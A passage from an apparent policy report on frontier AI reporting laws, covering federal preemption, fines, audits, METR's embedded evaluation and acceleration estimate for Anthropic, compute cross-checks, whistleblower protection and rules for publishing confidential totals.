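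Critics suspect Amodei's motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that his plan would give power to outside evaluators with ties to Anthropic. That is a fair concern about evaluators, but it applies less to a form that has fixed definitions and goes straight to the government.

### Whether a federal law should override the states

New York's DIGIT office could add some of these items to its quarterly summaries before Congress acts. A federal law could stop it by overriding state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption.

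President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's came into force three weeks later.

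Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes an objection from ARI's president, Brad Carson, that the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling".

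Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, which came a month later, covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It is unclear whether the word "new" exempts duties that states have already passed. A 2028 New York rule that added the number of agents to the quarterly summaries would almost certainly count as new.

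The clause has gaps that a state might use. It covers disclosures about a model only when they relate to catastrophic risk, so a state could ask for chip-hours as economic statistics, though a developer would probably sue. States would also keep control over what their governments buy. California could perhaps require the form from any developer that wants a state contract, but that would not reach a laboratory that has no products to sell.

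On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the full text. A state form that requires more numbers doesn't obviously protect anyone more, at least not directly, so the text should explicitly allow states to require fuller or more frequent reports.

Under ARI's neater solution to duplicate filings, a company that meets a federal requirement would also satisfy a state one, but only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. If New York and the federal regulator asked for the same six items, each developer would file once. New York would then need a copy, which it could get through a provision like the one in the FRONTIER Act that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the internal-use summaries.

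### One rulebook or several

Companies argue that they can't build a national product under 50 sets of rules. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, cites overlapping requirements, uncertainty and higher compliance costs in its *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about adoption.

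At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that states could define AI products differently and that the costs would hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him on a three-year ban: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

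Schruers's point about definitions is strong for internal-use reports. If California counted agents at their peak and New York counted the average, Developer A would report 42,000 to one and 18,000 to the other, and both figures would be correct. The point about small businesses hardly applies, because even the lowest spending threshold among these proposals is $100 million a year on training. A single federal form would be best, as long as Congress doesn't stop states from asking for the figures before that form exists.

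Congress is unlikely to settle this soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House referred it to committees on 23 July. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help the version that sets a minimum, but Trump could veto it. Fiefia doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. So did Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

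## Checking whether reports are true

Whichever government asks for these numbers, someone then has to find out whether they are right. A report can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different checks. Suppose that Developer A really did run 18,000 agents on average, but filed another figure:

| Fault | What Developer A might have filed | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9,000, which its staff know is wrong | Inspection of the logs, with a penalty behind it |
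| Omission | 12,000, leaving out every agent that runs on the unreleased M8 | A whistleblower, or outside data |
| Convenient definition | 3,000, counting each team of agents as one | An evaluator who works inside the company |
| Honest error | 16,500, because a script skipped one building | A routine audit |

A fine can deter only people who know that they are misreporting. A convenient definition is the hardest case to punish, since nobody has lied. When a company has left out a building by mistake, a fine can even do harm, because an engineer who later finds the error may keep quiet about it. Letting companies correct old filings without penalty for a year or so would probably produce better data.

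### What a false report costs

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that doesn't file, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in about $62,500 a minute, so it earned $1 million every 16 minutes. The other maximum fines for companies look like this at the same rate:

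| Duty | Maximum | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois registration, if missing or false | $1,000 a day | 1 second |
| Federal electricity surveys | $13,273 a day | 13 seconds |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 16 minutes |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 16 minutes, then 48 |
| US securities reports, if wilfully false | $25 million | Under 7 hours |
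| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

The AI Act's 3% limit on fines applies to the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's was below $5.2 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed this year could not exceed about $156 million. Three percent of its annualised first-half revenue would be about $977 million.

Economists often judge a fine by what a company can expect to pay, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968):

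expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

Suppose hiding an unreleased model for a quarter is worth $50 million to a company, and the company sees a one in ten chance that California will catch it. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000. At those odds, only a fine above $500 million would make the lie unprofitable. The current maximum would be too small even if the company were certain to be caught.

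The formula leaves out several factors. An attorney general might count four false quarterly summaries as four violations. Investors can sue, and at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a 1 percent fall would cost shareholders almost $10 billion. Executives who wilfully file false securities reports can go to prison. The formula also treats a company as a single rational decision-maker, but the person who fudges a number may be a manager under deadline pressure. A fine also doesn't correct the dataset unless the law makes the company file the right figure.

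Regulators can't easily raise the fines, but they can raise the chance of detection, and this needn't take many inspectors. Suppose that one in twenty of the experiments that Developer A lists as staff-approved had no approval. An inspector who picks 60 at random has this chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The answer is about the same whether the company ran 5,000 experiments or 500,000. This assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and the logs are complete.

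### Audits in Illinois, California and the White House accord

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Auditors must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. They judge whether the company substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls, the procedures it uses to catch its own mistakes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send both to the state.

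The first round of audits will probably be of limited use to a tracker, because auditors will check compliance with the law, which doesn't require companies to report the number of agents or chip-hours. An audit could confirm that a developer sent four summaries on time without establishing how many models it uses internally. If Illinois required such figures in the summaries, the same audits could cover them.

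California dropped audits from SB 53, and its legislators have since proposed rules for auditors in two bills from the 2025–26 session. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would require auditors who carry out state-mandated AI audits to enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take complaints. Under the 2025 draft of SB 813, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers. Neither draft required frontier developers to hire an auditor or certifier. An early version of SB 813 gave certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits, which encouraged them to volunteer for certification but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

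Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord, but it may still have some effect, because a signatory that turns an auditor away will have to explain this to its investors.

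### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and unreleased models. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October, a month after Amodei proposed the idea. Six employees of the nonprofit METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

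Anthropic can't block what METR publishes. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes two lower tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

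This kind of access is well suited to catching definitions chosen to suit the company. An annual auditor sees the figure that a company prepared for the audit, while someone working inside the company may also see the one that managers use in their own meetings. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank, unlike an AI company with this arrangement, can't remove its inspectors.

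### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already been working with Anthropic's data since August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of any speedup is due to AI. The project is separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began under different terms.

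METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces long passages of METR's report. They list what METR saw: benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on the company's records.

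The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before

The result was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress at its earlier rate in one year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

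According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. METR dated such models by the day most employees got access, which is close to the date of first use that a good reporting form would ask for.

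AI's share of the speedup is much less certain. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic is improving at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would supply 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. If AI's share were only 55 percent, still a majority, the rate without AI would be about 1.4 times the old one. No experiment supports either share. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

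In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight. A person can set up experiments much faster and still wait weeks for a training run. Counts of code call for the same caution. METR researcher Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, if each line is as good as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

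METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

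That is a decent reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from officials. Someone in government could read the full version, which is about 100 pages, and thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Until then, a tracker can record 1.9 as an estimate, with the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 and a note that much of the evidence is secret.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and Anthropic added that the factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures. The public wording is consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a much lower figure. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration",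 as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, months before Anthropic told investors to treat a threshold of this kind as reached.

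### Cross-checking the size of a cluster

Nobody needs a desk at the company to check how many chips it has, because suppliers keep records too. Take a cluster the size of the one in the sample inventory, with 80,000 B200 chips. Suppose that one developer rents all of it and spends a 92-day quarter (2,208 hours) on a single training run. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster draws:

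80,000 × 2 kilowatts = 160 megawatts

At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the rent for the quarter is:

80,000 × 2,208 × $3 ≈ $530 million

And at 40 percent of the rated 16-bit speed, the training run comes to:

1.8 × 10^20 × 7.95 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 operations

An official has to work backwards from these totals without knowing the exact power per chip, price or efficiency. The ranges below are rough assumptions, but they show how precise each check is.

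| Record | What the official has to allow for | Number of chips that would fit | Understatement caught | Overstatement caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's deliveries | 3% for spares and returns | 77,600–82,400 | Above 3% | Above 3% |
| Power draw | 1.7–2.3 kilowatts per chip | 70,000–94,000 | Above 13% | Above 18% |
| Rent | $2.50–$4.00 per chip-hour | 60,000–96,000 | Above 25% | Above 20% |
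| Training run | 30–50% of rated speed | 64,000–107,000 | Above 20% | Above 33% |

To stay under the threshold in the 2024 federal proposal, the company would have to claim fewer than 44,000 chips, and all of these records would contradict that claim. If it claimed 72,000, only the delivery records would contradict it. The cruder checks are still worth keeping, because delivery records don't show whether the chips remain at the site or were ever switched on.

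For the training check, the official needs to know what numerical precision the developer used. If it trained at 8 bits, its chips could run twice as fast, and as few as 32,000 might have been enough. Exaggeration is also easier to explain away than concealment, because a company with too little power for its claimed chips can say that many of them were idle, while idle chips can't explain too much power.

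Officials need to get the records from the chipmaker, the utility and the landlord, because a company that supplied all the copies itself could make them agree. The records don't help officials find a site that the company never reported. For that, they would need something like Epoch AI's satellite images. The records also don't show what the chips were used for. If Developer A relabelled AI-directed experiments as staff-approved ones, its power use and rent would be the same.

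### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee might notice the relabelling. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors about a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of what these employees disclose, which will give trackers a small new data series.

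A technician who knows that the chip count is false isn't in that group. California's general whistleblower law protects most employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but no California law requires a chip count, so misstating one may not be illegal. Better reporting duties would therefore widen what employees can safely report. Illinois will protect covered employees who report violations of its law or a substantial danger to the public, and it requires anonymous internal reporting channels.

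Unlike the state AI laws, securities law pays informants. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who can prove that Anthropic's filings mislead investors might earn far more than the most California could fine the company for one violation.

### Who checks the checkers

The usual objection to outside review is that reviewers depend on the companies they review. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The access probably matters more, since an evaluator can do little without it. So far, this dependence doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticising developers. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised its staff survey for its small sample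 and framing of questions. However, one evaluator's good record offers little protection if a developer can choose a different evaluator next year.

Commercial auditors also depend on their clients for income. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement for pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it can't show which of them caused these results.

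Illinois could copy most of this. It already plans to charge large developers fees, so it could assign and pay the auditors itself instead of letting each developer hire its own. Its independence rule forbids financial conflicts, but presumably doesn't count the audit fee as one.

The other objection is that very few people are qualified, and developers can outbid a state agency for almost any of them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Of their own 18 writers and advisers, one has since moved to Cal OES, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

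Checking reports would take fairly few people, though. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at six developers would take roughly 660 person-weeks a year, or about 13 people working full time, 52 weeks a year. They would need rare skills, and developers' own researchers would have to spend time explaining the data to them. But an ordinary auditor could check a utility bill or a delivery note for 80,000 chips, which would leave the specialists free to assess how much of a speedup is due to AI.

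## Protecting filings and publishing totals

Most of the laws that could collect data on frontier AI also keep it secret, so outsiders might learn nothing even if a regulator checked every figure. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a company's plans for an unreleased model are valuable to rivals and foreign spies. An industry-wide total is less sensitive, but it can still reveal what one company has when only five or six contribute to it.

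### What keeps the filings closed

| Law | What it protects | Who may still receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports, all exempt from the California Public Records Act | Incident and employee reports can go to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information | The Commission and national authorities; foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement |
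| Defense Production Act | Anything a company asks the government to keep confidential | The public, only if the president finds that secrecy harms national defense |
| Freedom of Information Act, exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Congress and other agencies, because the exemption applies only to requests from the public |

California's list of recipients doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The law, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, restricts these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so it is unclear whether a legislative committee could read them. Legislators might have to amend the law to find out whether it produces useful information.

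Article 78 also requires officials to delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. This is sensible for security, but it makes changes over time harder to track. If the AI Office obtained a developer's compute figures for an investigation, it might have to delete them when the investigation closed, leaving the developer with the only copy.

Under the Defense Production Act, an official who leaks a confidential filing can go to prison for up to a year. But the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes studies that combine many companies' survey answers, so a confidential survey of cluster owners could have produced a public total.

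The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption, for confidential commercial information, has covered more since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for each store's yearly food-stamp sales. Lower courts had long required proof that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm before it could be withheld. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. AI companies rarely publish their chip counts, so an agency that prints a promise of confidentiality on its form can probably refuse any request for them. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, though judges have disagreed about how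 much this adds for commercial information.

### The suit against California's training-data law

Companies can bring constitutional challenges against laws that require them to publish information. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was and whether the developer bought it. xAI has sued over the law. Although none of the topics concerns chips, the outcome will affect how much any state can make an AI company publish.

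xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company also argues that the law is too vague, but its claims about property and speech matter more for other disclosure duties.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation for taking it. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh the economic damage, the public purpose and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the secret. xAI's more ambitious claim is that disclosure is an outright seizure, and Hattingh knows of no company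 that has won with that argument.

The Court in *Monsanto* found a possible taking only for pesticide data that the company submitted while the law promised to keep it secret. Lawmakers who want to publish totals, or to release old filings after a few years, should therefore say so in the law before companies start filing.

xAI's other main argument is that California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts allow more compulsion for commercial speech, such as facts about a product for people who might buy it. The state must then show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary, a test called intermediate scrutiny. For other speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

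California replied that the law doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). On appeal, it argued that facts that help customers choose between models are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he found xAI's trade-secret claims too general because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from competitors'. He treated the summaries as commercial speech but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on that point, according to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First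 Amendment* (2026).

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges seemed skeptical of its case at the hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. However, one of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November, and the law remains in force. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries. OpenAI's only groups its data into broad sources, so xAI could probably comply without revealing much.

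### What the courts have allowed

At the hearing, the judges cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change, which are useful guides to which questions an AI disclosure form can include.

The drug case concerned an Oregon law that requires manufacturers to report prices, costs and the reasons for large price increases. Judges Koh and Bea (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, agreed that the manufacturers' takings claim failed but disagreed about their free speech claim. Koh, writing for the majority, upheld the reporting duty. Bea would have struck down several parts of it, but he accepted that Oregon could demand plain facts such as prices and total sales.

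In the climate case, decided on 9 November 2026, the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not make them report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of climate risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court did not treat data about other companies as commercial speech. The court also objected that the risk assessments would force companies to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

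A developer's count of its own chips looks much like a company's report of its own emissions. Asking a cloud company what its customers do with their chips would be riskier, so the developer should report its own use. The climate ruling may also make the risk assessments in state AI laws easier to challenge than a chip count, because the assessments also require companies to judge what might happen. Hattingh considers the frontier-AI laws safer than AB 2013 because they concern mass casualties and let companies leave out trade secrets, but he wrote ten months before the ruling.

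The Supreme Court could still change these rules. In June it asked the federal government for its views on the Oregon case (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). One issue in the case is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can reasonably expect to keep trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*). California would find it harder to use heavy regulation as an argument against AI developers' trade secret claims, because they have faced far less of it than drugmakers.

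Oregon's experience also shows that a disclosure law can survive in court and still lead to less disclosure than it seems to promise. The state posts reports online but normally leaves out trade secrets. By May 2020, manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. Manufacturers put the number of claims at more than 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon had not published any of the information those claims covered. An AI law should list the items that companies can't claim as trade secrets.

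### When a total is safe to publish

An aggregate statistic is a total or average that an agency publishes in a form that doesn't let readers work out any single company's figure. Statistical agencies commonly use these rules to decide whether a total is safe:

- **Minimum respondents:** withhold the total if fewer than a set number of companies contribute, often three. If there are only two, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.
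- **Dominance:** withhold it if a few companies account for too much of it, for example if the two largest have more than 85 percent.
- **p-percent:** withhold it if the amount left after removing the two largest companies is smaller than p percent of the largest.

As a formula, the p-percent rule withholds a total when:

total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

The rule prevents the second-largest company from closely estimating the largest company's holdings. Suppose four companies hold 50, 30, 12 and 8 units of compute. The second-largest can subtract its own 30 from the published total of 100 and conclude that the largest has at most 70, which is 20 units, or 40 percent, too high. If the holdings are 60, 35, 3 and 2, the same subtraction gives 65, which is only about 8 percent too high. With p set at 20, the agency can publish the total in the first case but not in the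 second.

| Holdings | Left after removing the two largest | 20% of the largest | p-percent rule | Dominance rule at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 12, 8 | 20 | 10 | Publish | Publish |
| 60, 35, 3, 2 | 5 | 12 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 45, 42, 7, 6 | 13 | 9 | Publish | Withhold |

A minimum of three respondents would let the agency publish all of these totals, including the one that exposes the company with 60. The dominance rule is too strict in the last row, where the closest rival's guess would still be 29 percent too high. The p-percent rule works better because it measures how accurate that guess would be.

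But it assumes the rival knows only its own figure. Suppose the company with 12 units in the first row publishes its holdings in a securities filing. The second-largest company can now subtract 30 and 12 from the total, which leaves 58 for the largest. That is only 16 percent too high, so the total is no longer safe to publish. Voluntary disclosure by one company can therefore make it harder to publish an official total for the rest. When an agency applies the rule, it should treat any figure that is already public as known to everyone.

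### Options for a handful of companies

Totals for frontier AI will often fail the p-percent rule, but an agency can publish some information in other ways. The table shows these methods applied to the unsafe example of 60, 35, 3 and 2.

| Option | What the public might see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A total between 64 and 128 | Hides small changes |
| Delay | A total of 100, two years late | Gives no early warning |
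| Index | A total 30% above the starting quarter | One leaked total reveals all the others |
| Concentration measure | As concentrated as two equal companies | Doesn't show the amount of compute |
| Consent | A total of 100, if the exposed companies agree | Companies can withdraw |
| Vetted researchers | Studies based on the individual filings | Few companies to study |

An agency could publish total compute as a range each quarter and the exact figure two years later, which would suit a fast-growing industry. From the range in the table, the second-largest company could conclude only that the largest has at most 93. If total compute doubled every seven months, as the capacity of the largest data center has, it would enter a new range about that often, which is often enough for a tracker to follow its growth. At that rate, a two-year-old total would be less than a tenth of the current one,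 so it would be of little use to rivals.

A concentration measure comes closest to answering who controls the compute. The usual one, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

50² + 30² + 12² + 8² = 3,608

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. That number is 2.8 here and 2.1 for the holdings of 60, 35, 3 and 2. An agency could round these to three and two.

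An unrounded index can let a company estimate a competitor's figure too closely, even when the total would be safe to publish alone. If the agency published a total of 100 and an index of 3,608, the company with 30 could subtract 900, the square of its own share, and take the square root of the remaining 2,708. It would learn that the largest company has at most 52. From the total alone, it could work out only that the figure was at most 70. The safest combination is a rounded concentration measure with a range for the total.

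In the unsafe example, the agency would need consent from both large companies, because the largest can estimate the second-largest's figure almost as well as the second-largest can estimate the largest's. The agency should ask for consent for several years at a time, so that a company can't withdraw as soon as the figures look bad.

Vetted researchers can study individual filings in a secure setting, as economists did with hedge funds' Form PF filings. The agency checks their results before release. Six developers are too few for most statistical work, and a finding about "one developer" might reveal which one it is. Researchers could still test whether the agency's definitions work and its totals are right.

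### How two safe tables can reveal a company

Suppose that five developers hold 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 units, and a federal agency publishes the total, 150. New York publishes a total of 120 for the four developers registered there. Both totals pass the p-percent rule easily, but anyone can subtract one from the other:

150 − 120 = 30

New York will publish its list of registered companies, so readers would also know which developer has the 30 units.

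Hiding a figure within a single table can fail in the same way. If a table shows a row's total and every entry but one, readers can calculate the missing entry, so the agency has to hide at least one more. Comparing two quarters' totals can also expose a developer that reports for the first time, because much of the increase may come from its compute. Agencies that publish overlapping totals need to check them together before release, or agree to cover the same companies.

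### California's first incident report

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It covers incidents the office has reviewed since the previous report, so an incident from December 2026 might not appear until 2028. The law doesn't prescribe a format.

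The difficulty here is the small number of incidents, more than the size of any company's figure. If the report counts two incidents at different companies, each company will know that the other incident happened at a rival. If it also gives a month and a short description, newspaper readers may be able to identify both companies. The office could hide any count below three, but then the report might be almost blank for years, and the public couldn't tell whether there had been two incidents or none.

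It would do better to publish exact counts and hold back the details:

- reports from developers and from the public, counted separately;
- reports reviewed, and reports still waiting;
- incidents in each of the law's four categories;
- incidents associated with internal use;
- developers that sent an internal-use summary.

The law doesn't require the last count, but its text doesn't seem to forbid it, and publishing it would give outsiders their first evidence of how many companies file these summaries. The office could release short descriptions of the incidents a year or two later.

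It should also compare its draft with the attorney general's yearly report on what employees disclose. If each report showed a single case of the same kind, the developer involved might realise that one of its staff had spoken to the state, and only a few people may have known enough to do so.

### When secrecy helps, and what it hides

The main argument for secrecy is that it makes companies more candid. Anthropic's August risk report supports this, since the private version was much clearer than the public one about how fast AI was speeding up research. But the difference also shows how much readers of a public version can miss.

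US law can also protect companies' filings more strongly than the AI laws do. When an agency collects data under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, it can use the data only for statistics, and an official who discloses them can face up to five years in prison. This would make it safer for a company to admit that its staff review only 5 percent of its AI-directed experiments. But a safety regulator couldn't act on the filing, so it would need to collect the information separately.

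Secrecy is hardest to justify when it hides concentration. Suppose the holdings in the earlier example went from 50, 30, 12 and 8 one year to 60, 35, 3 and 2 the next. An agency following the p-percent rule would publish the total in the first year and withhold it in the second, just as the two largest companies' share rose from 80 to 95 percent. The agency should at least state that it withheld the total because too few companies account for most of it, to alert readers to the change.

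Legislators could prevent the gap by deciding that the ownership of very large clusters isn't confidential. The United States already publishes each bank's assets and each power plant's capacity by name. An AI law could likewise publish the owner, main tenants and number of chips for each large cluster, and publish figures on agents, experiments and unreleased models only as ranges or totals. Companies would object that chip counts reveal their training plans. That is a reasonable concern for a cluster that has just opened, but publishing the counts six months late would address much of it. The chipmaker, the utility and the landlord also already know roughly how big the cluster is.
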